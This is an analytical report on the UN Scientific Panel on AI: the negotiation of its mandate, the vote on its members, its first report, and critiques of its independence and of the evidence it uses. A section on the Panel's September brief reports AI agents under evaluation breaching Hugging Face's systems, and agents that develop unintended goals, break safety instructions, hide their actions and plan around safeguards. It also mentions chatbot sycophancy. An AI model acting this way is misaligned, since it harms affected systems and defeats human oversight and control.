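On 17 July, the co-facilitators put a fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference* under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde, 2025), the covering note, set the deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. This revision limited members by affiliation but no longer by nationality, and it dropped a promise to give "due consideration" to member states' nominees. Delegations evidently did not agree to it, because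 a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The final resolution includes both limits and restores the promise.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. No state requested a recorded vote, but this is weaker evidence of support than 193 votes in favour would be. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for giving up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

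### The rules left unwritten

Oweke calls the resolution vague and attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on how experts prepare reports and make decisions. The Assembly created no such plenary for the Panel and no other process for writing its rules.

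Many of the safeguards that make an IPCC report credible are in the IPCC's rules of procedure. Resolution 79/325 does not require the Panel to send its drafts to outside experts for review, publish their comments, use calibrated language or record dissent. The Panel's members could adopt all of these practices, but they could also change them more easily than IPCC authors can. This may help them keep up with AI, but it gives readers less assurance that reports from different years meet the same standard.

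Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN officials. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and money, and lobbying governments to favour them. Member states therefore wanted UN staff to handle administration and logistics and leave the content to the experts. They declined to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. Under the resolution, support comes instead from across the UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI. The Advisory Body had wanted a single AI office to coordinate its proposals. Spreading the work reduces the risk that one agency will control the Panel, but a secretariat drawn from several agencies with no new budget may struggle to support 40 part-time experts on an annual deadline.

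### The Global Dialogue and the review of the mandate

The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation on AI. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
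- compatibility between countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The Advisory Body had proposed two meetings a year, at which governments could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their ability to respond. The resolution does not mention incident reports. Participants can discuss the Panel's findings but cannot approve or amend them, and the Dialogue's two co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

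Governments will have a chance to change the whole arrangement after the Dialogue meets in New York in 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting will consult them on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The fourth draft had called for a more formal result, a negotiated declaration.

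During that review, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. Until June 2025, the drafts had required a review of the Panel. Under the softer wording, the Assembly could let the date pass without a decision, and the resolution has no rule for what would happen then. It also sets no end date for the Panel, so the most natural reading is that the Panel would continue.

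The first members' three-year terms began in February 2026, so a decision at the review could come more than a year before those terms end. By September 2027 the Panel should have presented two annual reports. Governments that dislike those reports cannot change the wording, but they could try to narrow or end the Panel's mandate.

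## The panel's members, first reports and critics

After the General Assembly created the panel, the UN held an open call for members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Panel's FAQ page. Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Fifteen come from WEOG, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. WEOG has a little over a third of the seats, compared with half of the respondents to the Pulse Check.

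On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. According to the panel's *Panel Members* page, Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

### The vote on the members

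Unlike the resolution that created the Panel, the list of members went to a recorded vote, at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

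The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The Panel has no power to regulate, so her complaint about regulation does not apply to it. AI also bears directly on human rights, one of the missions she named, which weakens her complaint about the UN's mandate.

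Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members because of the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that expert alone.

The Panel's supporters mostly responded to the United States. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Mexico's representative praised the care taken in the selection and the balance of disciplines and regions. Guterres, quoted by Euronews (2026), said the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The UN's summary of the debate contains no reply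 about the Russian bank.

The UK's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

### How the Panel wrote its first report

The UN had planned for the Panel to present its first annual report at the Global Dialogue in July, four months after its first meeting. On 19 June, Bengio told the General Assembly that there had been time only for a preliminary assessment, and that the first annual report would follow in 2027 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He said the members had formed seven working groups, one for each domain of the report, and chosen where to contribute. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team to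 make urgent decisions.

According to the UN's transcript of the launch press conference, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half. Three United Nations University staff helped edit and draft it, and answered to the Panel on content.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers these domains:

- the science of AI and its likely course
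- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel describes the report's content as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The Advisory Body used nearly the same wording in 2024. Ressa has made a stronger claim, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agree.

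These two descriptions do not quite match. If a member can reject individual points, some points may go further than the least worried member would accept, and readers cannot tell which. The Panel describes disagreements in the research, especially among economists, but it does not record dissent among its own members or say how many had to agree before a claim was included.

### Findings, gaps and the evidence dilemma

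Most of the Panel's figures go up to about May 2026. By then, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2025.

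The findings on work are less clear. Employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers a narrow age group, so part of the difference could come from whom the researchers counted.

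The Panel describes an education trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. When the researchers tested them later, those who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed, but the hints reduced this harm.

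An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

The Panel's central idea is what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. At the launch, Bengio suggested that governments look for decisions that would hold up under several plausible futures, including one in which progress stalls and one in which it accelerates.

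In its fourth chapter, the Panel lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI raises the risk that non-state actors will cause a pandemic
- the environmental cost of AI, for which there is no standard way of reporting
- the full effects of the global supply chain, from mining to data annotation and disposal
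- whether existing governance instruments work
- how people's individual dealings with AI add up to effects on society

The report's economic projections differ widely. One forecast has AI adding less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in a scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply.

According to the same chapter, the Panel's mandate does not cover military AI, autonomous weapons or the military aspects of the misuse of chemical and biological technologies, so the Panel left them out.

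### The Geneva dialogue and the question of recommendations

The Panel prepared the report for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 30 Panel members were due to attend, according to the Panel's launch press release. In June, governments had told the co-chairs what they hoped to get from the report. The Group of 77 and China asked whether it would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", particularly for developing countries, and how the Panel would approach finance and technology transfer. The European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest and settled scientific disagreements.

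The Panel cannot meet the first request, because its reports must be non-prescriptive. At the launch, a journalist told Bengio that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to act. He replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as had happened to some extent in the disputes over the IPCC's summaries. The Panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue would discuss policy.

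The members did not always keep to this division. They write, "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems." They suggest that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help", and call a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between companies, scientists and governments. These suggestions are mild, but a panel that must be independent of the UN as well as of governments should be careful about recommending the UN's own projects.

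The fund has also drawn criticism on its merits. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* argues that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. Guterres told governments at the launch "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*.

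### The September brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), loss of control means that people have no reliable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it:

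1. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that its developers did not intend.
2. It has the capability to pursue that goal.
3. Its environment allows it to do so.

All three had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory.

The Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. The immediate lesson it draws is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards are falling behind capabilities. It is more concerned that agents trained with today's methods can develop goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better security would help with the first problem, but agents that understand a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

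The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This position is sensible because one incident is weak evidence about training methods in general, which is why the Panel compares it with wider research. The Panel is bolder on politics. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, a phrase associated at the UN with the Security Council. Governments would probably have disputed that sentence if they had been asked to approve the brief line by line.

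The Panel can work faster than the IPCC. The brief came out about two months after the incident, whereas the IPCC's two rounds of review alone take at least 16 weeks.

The Panel worked quickly partly because it did less checking. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

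The executive summary of the July report misstates two findings from the main text. In the summary, the Panel credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In the main text, the tenfold increase is in data throughput, which is a much weaker claim, because a laboratory can gather data ten times faster without discovering materials ten times faster. The Panel also writes in the summary that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but the figure in the main text is roughly 60 per cent, since 1940, and only for the United States. A careful outside reviewer would probably have caught both errors, which are in the part of the report that ministers are most likely to read.

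The trade-off seems reasonable for a brief on a recent incident, as long as governments treat the conclusions as provisional. It will be harder to justify in an annual report meant to serve as the world's shared evidence.

### Industry ties and undisclosed interests

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, and doubts whether the Panel can avoid the industry's influence. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported the appointment of one of them, Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind.

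There is a case for including people from industry, because companies build nearly all of the leading models and the panel would know less about how they do it without them. The four industry members cannot dictate a consensus on a panel of 40. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

But the public cannot see those disclosures, which is the main complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every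 declaration, set up a committee on conflicts of interest and adopt rules for when members must stand aside.

The Panel's funding has raised similar worries. The Panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund rooted in technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close links with donors who had financed the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links do not show that anyone changed a finding, but itemised declarations would let readers judge such allegations.

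Scientists also have a stake in their own ideas. The Panel's explanation of language models adapts an article co-written by one member, Bernhard Schölkopf, and its claims about neglected languages rely on a paper co-written by another, Anna Korhonen. Specialists sometimes have to cite themselves, but this is easier to accept when outsiders have reviewed the choice of evidence.

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should also explain its choice of topics. They argue that its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe mirrors the research of its most prominent members, and that it covers the harms of existing systems less thoroughly. This is only partly fair, as the Panel gives whole domains to human rights, culture and children. Their stronger criticism is that the Panel faults developers for testing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them,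 without explaining how it corrects for this.

The July report has no published method for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts or settling disagreements, so the UK's February request was still unmet. Oweke writes that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves. They have some time, because the full report is not due until the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Bengio has raised the possibility of a system for consulting outside experts. The Panel also plans briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work.

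### Who is missing from the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the wording of the July report. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, though the EU's AI Act still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel writes of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or where objectives come from.

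Salvaggio argues that governments that see AI as acting on its own will try to restrain the machine and overlook the company behind it. The best example of this view is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened the habit, and then released them.

The Panel does address the companies' role elsewhere, writing that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio quotes the second passage with approval but considers it inconsistent with much of the rest of the text.

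Salvaggio also argues that the Panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody planned. Behaviour can be both, because a developer's training choices can produce conduct that the developer did not want but is still responsible for. In September, Bengio said that the Hugging Face incident raised serious questions about how companies train agents, which places responsibility on the companies, as Salvaggio wants. The definition would be better if it included the people who build and deploy AI, and the Panel could add them without changing any of its findings.

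### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, five months before the Panel's report. The two differ in several ways:

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A General Assembly resolution | A request from governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with a focus since 2026 on emerging risks at the frontier |
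| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | A writing team under Bengio, with more than 100 experts contributing |
| Comments on drafts | No outside review described for the first report | Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and outside reviewers |

The Panel relies heavily on the other report for its account of risk, citing it on the weakness of safety testing, the dangers of open models, the fragmented state of governance and even the "evidence dilemma". A government that reads the same warning in both should not count it as two independent findings. Having the same chair makes contradictions less likely, but it also removes a check, because scientists working under a different chair might have weighed the evidence differently.

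The UN says the Panel does not duplicate existing work because it provides continuing assessments, unlike "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That description does not fit the International AI Safety Report, which has had two editions and updates in between. The Panel's broader scope is a better defence. It has written about crop forecasting, medical mistranslation in Tigrinya and AI tools for health workers in Rwanda, which are outside the scope of a report on frontier risks.
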